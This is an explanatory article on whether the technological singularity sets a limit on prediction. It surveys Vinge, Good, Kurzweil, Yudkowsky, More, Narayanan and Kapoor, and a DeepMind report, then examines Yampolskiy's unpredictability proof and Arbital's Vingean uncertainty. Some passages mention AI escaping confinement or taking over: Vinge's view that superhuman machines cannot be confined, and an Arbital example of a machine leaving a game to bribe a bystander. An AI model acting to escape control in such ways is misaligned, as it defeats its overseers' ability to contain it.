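# Whether the technological singularity is a limit of prediction

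## Where the idea of a limit on prediction comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which technology changes the world radically and fast. Most writers on the subject take the transition to be the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, usually as artificial intelligence (AI). The American science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, gave the idea its best-known form. He also claimed that people who live before the transition cannot foresee what comes after it. He worded this claim differently over the years, and the versions vary considerably in how much foresight they rule out.

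The idea of a limit on prediction began as a problem in writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister found the plot dull, apart from the chimpanzee on which the scientists would test the device, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story first. The editor John W. Campbell bought that story, "Bookworm, Run!", for the magazine *Analog*. Vinge planned to follow it with the "important story", which had a human hero, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

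Vinge described the letter in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers* and drew a general lesson from it. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, they will have brought history to a kind of singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down". People would then need new models, and the world would pass beyond their understanding. Vinge put these two claims in one sentence, but they are far from equivalent, because people who need a new model may still find one.

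### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" had already appeared in print in connection with technological progress. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician written a year after his death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. Ulam reports this in one sentence, in his own words rather than von Neumann's, just after describing von Neumann's worry that civilization might lose interest in abstract science. Ulam mentions neither intelligent machines nor any limit on forecasting.

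In complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no single value, not even infinity. The function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0: it grows without limit as z approaches zero through positive numbers and approaches zero as z does so through negative ones. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the phrase in this exact sense. He did describe his friend's forecasting in similar language, as "a sort of analytic continuation" of history, a reference to the method mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it. Von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were mostly right, but the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not happen.

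The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which intelligent machines design still better ones and human intelligence falls far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the argument back to Good's writing of 1959 and quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and eventually to take control.

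I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. His prediction about its design was more accurate. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. He also thought that a theory of the brain would partly explain how this first machine behaved. He gave up predicting only when he came to its successors, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This limit on prediction applies only to the engineering of later generations.

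### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. He presented the full argument ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The paper starts from the premise that technology will soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and it describes four ways this might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with the people who use them. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

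All the routes except the biological one depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge expected the event within thirty years, largely because of that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept the same window, which as of late 2026 has about four years left.

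He then pointed out that natural selection tests a change by trying it out on living animals, while people can run the trial in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still, he argued, would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. They could also create minds more intelligent than themselves, each in less time than the last. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably arrive in the twenty-first century.

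Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version for the *Whole Earth Review*, described a point at which people must throw out their old models and "a new reality rules". He offered little direct argument that the old models would fail, and he admitted that he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the event. He did report that in his own trade, writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years away. A galactic empire might once have seemed the business of posthumans, but now even an interplanetary one did.

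Campbell may have been right that nobody could write Vinge's story. A novelist has to supply a character's particular thoughts and decisions, which is very hard, perhaps impossible, when the character is much cleverer than the author. A forecaster can often manage with less detail, and can consider whether people would survive, or whether the new minds would spread beyond Earth, without working out what anyone would say. The difficulty of writing the story therefore doesn't show that nothing can be said about the world in which it takes place.

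Vinge himself said quite a lot about the singularity. In the same essay, he argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. He expected the new minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and he asked what would become of the self once someone could copy and merge pieces of it. He thought the best guesses would come from considering "strong superhumanity", by which he meant a mind of a different quality rather than a human-like mind that runs fast. (A thousand years of a dog's thinking, even sped up, might never add up to a human insight.) He also said that if no singularity were coming, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

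### What the metaphor implies

The term "singularity" suggests that something becomes infinite. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge for *Wired*, Kelly (1995), not Vinge, explained a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite. Three years later, Vinge wrote that he had certainly not meant this, and that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness.

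Mathematicians use "singularity" more broadly, for any point where a function stops being well behaved, even if it doesn't become infinite there. The function 1/x becomes infinite at zero, while the graph of the absolute value of x only has a corner there, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Vinge (2005) had this wider sense in mind, in which some regularity disappears. He also borrowed from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicts places where gravity is so intense that spacetime breaks down and the theory no longer describes what happens. The term appealed to Vinge because it suggested a spot where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description.

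Physicists who find a singularity in their equations usually take it as a sign that general relativity is incomplete and look for a better theory, rather than deciding that nobody can know anything about black holes. The parallel conclusion about the technological singularity would be that present models of the future stop working at a certain point. How well other models might do would still be an open question.

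### A strong claim and a weak one

Vinge's wording in the 1995 interview went much further. The reason for the name, he told Kelly, "is that things are completely unknowable beyond that point". (He was also looser about the date, saying only that it would happen within 50 years if his ideas were true.)

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself, and Vinge replied to them. In earlier conversations, the usual objection was that nobody could build a machine with human-level intelligence. This group mostly accepted that such machines could be built, but objected to the claim that what came after them was unknowable. Hanson begged Vinge to disavow the word "unknowable", because it had stopped many capable people from thinking seriously past a certain point.

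Vinge softened his position, restating it as two propositions. The first was that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. He had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that human minds are general enough to understand higher ones in outline, and he had come to find that view more plausible over the previous five or ten years. His intuition still favored the stronger version of his claim, and he returned to it later. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007) compared people imagining events after the singularity to a flatworm imagining opera.

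There are two claims to test. The strong unpredictability claim is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds human ability in virtually every intellectual field. The weak unpredictability claim is that progress after superintelligence would be much harder to understand and foresee than past progress. One sound, useful forecast is enough to refute the strong claim. The weak claim could be true even if many forecasts succeed, as long as they are fewer or vaguer than the ones people could make about earlier periods.

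The choice between them has practical consequences. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, observed that anyone who accepted the strong claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did now. Vinge accepted something close to this in 2007, when he called long-term thinking impractical in a singularity future. Yet in 1998 he had called speculation about superhuman minds a matter of life and death if the transition turned out to be gradual. It is hard to see how speculation could matter that much unless some of it can be right by more than luck.

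### What it means to predict

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and one of the 1998 commentators, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable and asked what "unpredictable" means. Few predictions are as near-certain as tomorrow's sunrise. In Nielsen's account, the future is predictable to the degree that people can assign unequal probabilities to its possibilities. For example, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the information available beforehand justified a very high probability that he would.

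Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probability p of each possibility. In a two-way race, even chances give one bit of uncertainty, the maximum, while chances of 90 and 10 percent give about 0.47 bits. In these terms, the strong claim requires uncertainty to stay at its maximum on every useful question about the world after superintelligence, while the weak claim requires only that uncertainty be well above its level for comparable questions in the past. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to maintain that people can make no useful predictions at all about such a world, though he was unsure how much anyone could say about its social, political and economic institutions.

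Unequal probabilities should pass his test only if evidence supports them, since anyone can write down unequal numbers. The result also depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who gives human survival and human extinction equal chances seems to have no opinion, but if survival is divided into a thousand different futures, the same person considers extinction a thousand times as likely as the average one of them. A forecast can also pass the test but be too vague to help anyone decide anything, and such a forecast would not refute the strong claim.

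Much also depends on what one is trying to predict. Suppose that a superintelligence will some day send a probe to another star. One could try to predict the date when a machine capable of this first exists, a single action such as which engine the machine will choose, or the outcome, meaning whether the probe arrives, whatever engine it carries. One could also predict outer bounds, which hold for every possible choice. If relativity is right, for instance, the probe cannot overtake a beam of light that leaves at the same moment. Finally, one could try to predict what life would be like for anyone living among the minds that built the probe.

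A person can make one of these kinds of prediction well and the others badly. Knowing the speed limit doesn't help anyone predict the launch date, and Vinge gave a 25-year window for the arrival of minds whose later actions he called completely unknowable. Writers mostly had trouble predicting single actions and daily life, since those are what a story needs. Bostrom thought that ignorance about daily life might outlast the other kinds, since people could know in the abstract which values would shape the future and still have no feeling for what it would be like to live in it.

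## Rival accounts of the singularity and what each says can be forecast

In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three things: extremely steep technological progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and a future that nobody can predict. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but one can be true without the others. If progress became very steep and superintelligence arrived, yet people foresaw the results fairly well, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal, but worth settling so that people don't misunderstand each other. Vinge replied that he saw steep progress as a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

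Bostrom also considered steep progress without superintelligence. He thought that mature nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule, would greatly speed up progress but would not bring a singularity by itself, because complex machines would still be very hard to design. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes the opposite case, superintelligence without acceleration, which comes from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this case, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence follows the straight line Y(t) = a + bt, starting far below the human level. People are bad at telling one low level of machine intelligence from another, so for years they notice hardly any progress. They are then astonished when machines pass through the fairly narrow human range, although the pace of progress has not changed. Anyone who had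 measured the line could have predicted when this would happen.

Anders Sandberg, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, had by then distinguished three versions of the singularity. In one, a transcension, people change into something completely different and unknowable. Another is a prediction horizon, a date after which people today can't predict or understand much of what happens. Unlike a transcension, a horizon depends on what the observer knows, so better knowledge could move it. Sandberg thought transcension the most dangerous version because people used it to end discussion, much as some believers use "It is the Will of God".

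His remaining version, the inflexion point, is the moment when progress starts to slow down. Sandberg's 2009 overview models it with a logistic curve. If X is the amount of knowledge, K is all there is to know and g is a constant, then knowledge grows at the rate gX(K − X). Growth is slow at first because X is small, peaks at the inflexion point, where X = K/2, and then slows as less remains to be discovered. A singularity of this kind would probably make forecasting easier in the long run, since each later decade would bring less change than the last.

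### Three schools of thought

The overview lists nine meanings of "singularity" and sorts the main ones into three groups, which nearly match the three schools of thought Yudkowsky (2007) described. He separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The Event Horizon school, for which Yudkowsky names only Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only someone at least as smart as those minds could know what they would do, so the future after them is "absolutely unpredictable". The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school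 is I. J. Good's feedback loop, and its strong claim is that the loop runs away quickly and ends in superintelligence.

The core claims support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, people will be able to improve on human intelligence sooner. Better minds will then produce better technology, including technology for improving minds, and the world they shape will probably be strange.

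The strong claims of the three schools conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes a prediction that the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. They also assume that the trend will keep its pace, whereas an intelligence explosion would break it by replacing human researchers with much faster ones. The strong Event Horizon claim also conflicts with the intelligence explosion school. Yudkowsky considered it a good bet that people with enhanced minds would use them to design the next enhancement, which is a prediction about what smarter minds will do.

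### Smooth curves and fixed dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of smooth curves. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) attributes acceleration to feedback. Engineers use one generation of tools to build the next, and a technology attracts more research money as it gets cheaper. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches a limit. Kurzweil expects engineers to find a new method each time, so that the overall curve keeps rising after progress from each method levels off.

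Kurzweil estimates that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade. At the pace of the year 2000, the whole twentieth century amounts to about 20 years of progress, and the twenty-first to about 20,000. The larger figure is the total if each decade runs throughout at the speed it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate climbs continuously, the total is nearer 15,000, which makes little difference to his argument. A more serious problem is that progress may not be measurable in years at all. Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. People who compile such lists probably include more of the recent events, which they know best, and that alone would make the gaps shrink toward the present.

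Computing power is easier to measure. Kurzweil wrote that it was doubling about every year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), later put the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. Over twenty years, yearly doubling multiplies computing power by about a million, while growth of 1.5 times a year multiplies it by about 3,300, so even a smooth trend can mislead a forecaster who gets its rate wrong. Companies have more than made up the difference by spending more, and the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

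Kurzweil used such trends to predict that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, that good software models of it would exist by the mid-2020s, and that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing indistinguishably from a person. He put the singularity at 2045, and he kept the 2029 and 2045 dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In his account, growth never becomes infinite but looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their minds. Kurzweil found it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past that point, and he described what he saw at length, including tiny robots in the bloodstream, very long lives, and a civilization that spreads intelligence through the universe. Kurzweil, the most famous believer in a coming singularity, therefore rejects the strong unpredictability claim.

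Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a similar account in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", which sounds like Vinge, but Altman uses "event horizon" to mean a point of no return and makes forecasts beyond it. He describes one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He wrote that systems that could work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, although their lives would be wildly different in other ways.

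His prediction for 2026 came true. Genewein and colleagues note that by the end of the year, AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and had generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. These results support his view of what AI can do, but they provide little evidence about how gentle the change will be.

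### A fast intelligence explosion

In the strong version of the intelligence explosion, progress stops following the old curve. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average. Suppose each improvement to an AI system leads to 0.9 further improvements of similar size. One improvement then produces about ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 instead, the hundredth round alone contains nearly 14,000 improvements. A small change in the average can turn a modest advance into an explosion, and someone watching the first few rounds might struggle to tell which was under way.

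The average may change over time. It could fall from above 1 to below it if researchers use up the easy improvements first, as Hanson objected in 1998. It could also rise for a time as the systems get better at research. Some versions of the scenario go further and assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size and the formula reaches infinity in finite time. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized this assumption.

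Advocates of a fast intelligence explosion can predict its speed without knowing its date. Yudkowsky argued that technological progress would come to depend on the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and that superintelligence would appear before the process reached physical limits. He did not say what year this would start. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how automated AI research might lead to superintelligence around the end of 2027. Its dates make it much easier to check than Yudkowsky's argument, although they could be wrong without refuting the mechanism.

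Yudkowsky has become more definite about the outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They consider this much easier to foresee than when or how it would happen. Whether or not they are right, a forecast of extinction is useful, so their argument is incompatible with the strong unpredictability claim.

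### A surge held back by the rest of the world

Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet worked out how to raise it. A machine that thought like a person at a thousand times the speed would still lack fundamentally better ideas about intelligence and would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

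Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, Max More expected the world to change more slowly, because a superintelligence would need money and would have to work with people, companies and slower machines. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around them. The speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress speeds up impressively without a sudden break. Improvements that others expected within hours or weeks might take years, decades or even centuries.

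Vinge still expected an extremely fast transition, although he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He also doubted that obsolete infrastructure would hold technology back for long, since new systems would be so much better and so easy to install that owners would have to replace the old ones.

The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the matter, because More had allowed that advances made by pure reasoning might face fewer obstacles than physical or organizational ones, and a proof doesn't require a laboratory, factory or permit. A field such as medicine would be a better test of his scenario, since even a good idea has to go through trials on patients. If AI shortened the whole path from an idea to an approved drug as much as it has shortened the search for some proofs, the Surge would look much less plausible.

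### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge described in some detail how the singularity might fail to happen. He thought the most likely obstacle was software, and in his 1998 reply he proposed a half-serious rule called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Under Vinge's rule, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software can do. Vinge did not present the rule as true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

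In a 2007 talk, Vinge described a future he called "The Age of Failed Dreams", in which the singularity has still not arrived by 2040. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop buying faster hardware because nobody can make good use of it, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law ends even though physics would have let it continue. People are left with extraordinarily good entertainment and huge databases that no program can properly use.

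In 1998, Vinge also said he would bet on failure if the creation of large systems remained deterministic engineering, but that the singularity was probably on its way if developers of very powerful systems turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Developers of today's leading AI systems train large neural networks on data instead of writing out each rule, and the networks often behave in ways their makers did not specify. The change took longer than fifteen years, but by Vinge's test it is evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams.

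A future without superintelligence might still be hard to forecast. Vinge sketched three long-term possibilities: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a peaceful golden age that might last tens of thousands of years, and a cycle in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the cycle more plausible than the golden age, but he said that people knew almost nothing about how deep or long the collapses would be, because they have only one history to learn from. Even so, he thought that planning beyond the next fifty years could be of great practical importance in such a future. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

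### AI as normal technology

Vinge's failure scenario requires AI capabilities to stall. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, but they think capabilities could keep improving and still take decades to transform society (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

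In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. It attributes the delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on society to a chain of steps. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. People must then learn to use the product well, and organizations and laws may have to change before anyone gets the full benefit. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to self-improving AI, arguing that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

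Their claim about prediction almost reverses Vinge's. They think technical capabilities are more predictable than social effects, and call the effects of AI in three to five years "anyone's guess", even if AI itself stops improving. They also accept a limit on longer-range prediction. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. This limit comes from future inventions and people's choices about them, and would exist even without a superhuman intelligence.

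Interest in the essay rose in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this made little sense, because their argument was about how fast AI spreads through society and did not depend on capabilities stalling. For the same reason, they said, a new breakthrough should not count against it. The proofs of 2026 therefore do not undermine their main argument, although they make it harder to regard AI capabilities as ordinary. Faster adoption in hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions would be much stronger evidence against the argument.

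Some critics object to the word "normal". *ai is not normal technology* asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. On the opposite side, *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticizes writers who treat advanced AI as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor call their position as much a prescription as a prediction, because they want people to use institutions to shape what AI does. Whether such a forecast comes true depends partly on whether people follow its advice.

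### A series of transformations

The Google DeepMind report falls between these positions. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They describe four paths from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate together: larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating systems, and AI that improves AI. They think that if progress keeps accelerating, society may go through several transformations in a row instead of a single sudden one.

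They consider growth in computing easier to forecast than what computing will achieve. Each year, hardware improves by about 1.5 times, spending on it grows by about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The combined gain is 11.25 times, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in a decade. AI capabilities might rise in proportion, or equal gains in capability might require exponentially more computing, which is close to what Vinge imagined in his rule about software.

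Even without better AI, falling costs would matter a great deal. If the cost of an AI task falls fourfold every year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost slightly less than $1,000 in ten years. The researchers call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the work today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity. They think some degree of it is highly plausible even if their estimates are off by some orders of magnitude.

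This could slow down if developers run short of good training data, investors stop increasing their spending, more advanced systems need far more computing, or new ideas become harder to find. Some tasks may also still need people, who would then hold up everything else. The researchers describe AI progress as a race between forces that speed it up and forces that slow it down, in which a small difference in growth rates has a large effect over time. For example, an estimate that assumes effective compute grows 12-fold a year would, after ten years, be about 58 times as high as one that assumes 8-fold growth. The researchers recommend using several models and revising the forecasts often.

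### Comparing the scenarios

The table compares the six scenarios on the kinds of prediction distinguished earlier: dates, single actions, outcomes, outer bounds and daily life. Advocates of all six make some claim about outcomes, but none tries to predict a superintelligence's particular choices.

| Scenario | Dates | Single actions | Outcome | Outer bounds | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
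| Smooth acceleration (Kurzweil) | Turing test by 2029, singularity in 2045 | No particular choices | People merge with machines, and intelligence spreads through the universe | The physics of computation, and perhaps the speed of light | Described at length, including virtual reality and very long lives |
| Fast intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky) | No fixed year, but very fast once the loop starts | Only a general bet that smarter minds will improve themselves | Superintelligence, and human extinction if developers use present methods | Physical limits, reached only after superintelligence | Little description |
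| Surge (More) | No fixed year; superintelligence may take years to centuries after human-level AI | Only a general need to seek money and cooperation | Superintelligences join the existing economy | The pace of experiments, organizations and physical work | Faster change without a sudden break |
| No singularity (Vinge) | Warning signs instead of a date | No superintelligence exists | A nuclear standoff, a golden age or repeated collapse | Software that gains little from better hardware | Excellent entertainment and poorly used databases |
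| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Transformation over decades | They reject the idea of superintelligence | Profound but gradual change, which institutions can shape | Obstacles outside the AI system | Guesswork beyond the next few years |
| Series of transformations (Genewein and colleagues) | Trends in computing, with wide margins for capabilities | No particular choices | Several transformations, or a plateau | Limits set by physics and the theory of computation | Cheap cognitive work, with most other questions left open |

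## Whether a less intelligent mind can predict a more intelligent one

The most common argument for Vinge's limit on prediction comes from chess. If you knew exactly where a stronger player would move in every position, you could make the same moves and play just as well. You can't play that well, so you can't know all the moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), extends this to any domain too complicated for perfect play. Less intelligent agents in such a domain can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The entry gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built it to play better than they did.

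Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a weaker player can predict every move a stronger player would make, soon enough to use the prediction.
2. The weaker player can then make those moves in their own games.
3. Anyone who always makes the stronger player's moves plays at least as well as the stronger player.
4. The weaker player would therefore not be weaker, which contradicts the supposition.

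The contradiction shows only that the weaker player must fail to predict some of the stronger player's moves. Even a beginner can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a piece, and predicting 95 percent of the grandmaster's moves would be consistent with the argument. The beginner would still get two predictions wrong on average in a game of 40 moves, and one bad move can lose a game.

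### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied the same reasoning to superintelligence. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even if we know its final goals. In his proof, a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

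Yampolskiy's proof rules out only predictions that are made "precisely and consistently". He says it leaves room for statistical predictions that do better than chance, although he expects these to be limited, especially for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar domain. A person who correctly predicted nine out of ten of a superintelligence's decisions would not contradict the proof.

Predicting a decision enables someone to make it only if the prediction is detailed enough. Someone could correctly predict that a superintelligence will design a vaccine against a new virus without knowing how to design one. To copy the decision, they would have to predict which molecules it will choose. The proof therefore applies to predictions detailed enough to copy the decision from, but vaguer ones may still be very useful. A health ministry would benefit from knowing that a vaccine was coming, even if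 nobody there could have designed it.

The predictions must also cover unfamiliar situations. An experienced assistant may be able to predict a manager's answer to every routine request but still be unable to run the company in a crisis. Yampolskiy avoids this problem by supposing that the person can predict all the superintelligence's decisions, including the unusual ones. His proof therefore doesn't rule out predicting all the routine ones.

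According to Yampolskiy, a person who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is equally smart. This is reasonable if intelligence means making good decisions, however one arrives at them. If intelligence also means making them quickly and without help, two minds could make identical decisions and still differ in intelligence.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay that builds on Yampolskiy's work, bases a second proof on world models, which agents use to predict the effects of their actions. The essay argues that more intelligent agents have better world models, and that predicting such an agent means capturing its model. A less intelligent agent would have to do this with a worse model, which the essay treats as a contradiction. The essay also argues that the less intelligent agent is unlikely to compensate by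 using a simpler or faster method, because the pressures that make an agent intelligent usually make it efficient too, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

This version treats unpredictability as a matter of degree, so it applies to gradually improving AI systems as well as to a finished superintelligence. But it rules out no more than Yampolskiy's proof does, because a model that is worse overall can still be right about a particular choice. A meteorologist has a far better model of the weather than her neighbor, but he can still predict that she will take an umbrella when the sky turns black.

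### Machine help, extra time and simple games

Arbital limits Vinge's principle to people who predict "without machine aid". Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue on a second computer could predict the original's moves, provided that both ran exactly the same calculation. They could also use the copy to play superb chess. This fits the argument, because the person gains both abilities at once, though only in combination with the computer.

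A reader of the entry pointed out that a person could also work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, though it would take far too long. The reader therefore doubted that the program was more intelligent than people, rather than just faster. If a program examines a billion positions before it moves, and a person needs one minute for each, predicting the move would take the person about 1,900 years. Vinge's principle is best understood as a limit on what a mind can predict in the time it has.

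Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can determine, for every program, whether the program will show a given nontrivial behavior. He mentions computational irreducibility as well, the idea that people can learn what some programs will do only by running them. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program, and engineers can choose to build programs that allow such proofs.

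Vinge's principle doesn't apply to games that people can play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this is true only if the machine can't act outside the game. A machine that could turn its circuits into a radio and get onto the internet, for example, could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

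Even in tic-tac-toe, people can predict the result more easily than the moves. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so knowing how to play perfectly doesn't tell you which opening move a perfect player will choose. An agent can therefore be unpredictable without being more intelligent than the person trying to predict it. Arbital similarly argues that programs that search for solutions where people seldom look can surprise people while being less capable overall.

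### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

People who couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves still knew that it would try to win and was good at it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but surer of the result it will reach, and illustrates the idea with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue.

Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. Your probabilities are well calibrated, so Deep Blue makes the moves you consider 10 percent likely 10 percent of the time. If there are 20 legal moves, you can be well calibrated without knowing any strategy by giving each one 5 percent. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities you would write down for Deep Blue in the same position. Your forecast of RandomBlue's next move is therefore identical to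 your forecast of Deep Blue's, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

Suppose, to simplify, that ten times in a game the program has to choose between a move that keeps its winning position and one that throws it away. You can't tell which is which, so you give each move 50 percent. Deep Blue finds the right move every time, while RandomBlue has one chance in 1,024 of doing so. You are equally bad at predicting both programs, but Deep Blue's choices, unlike RandomBlue's, depend on facts about the position that you have missed.

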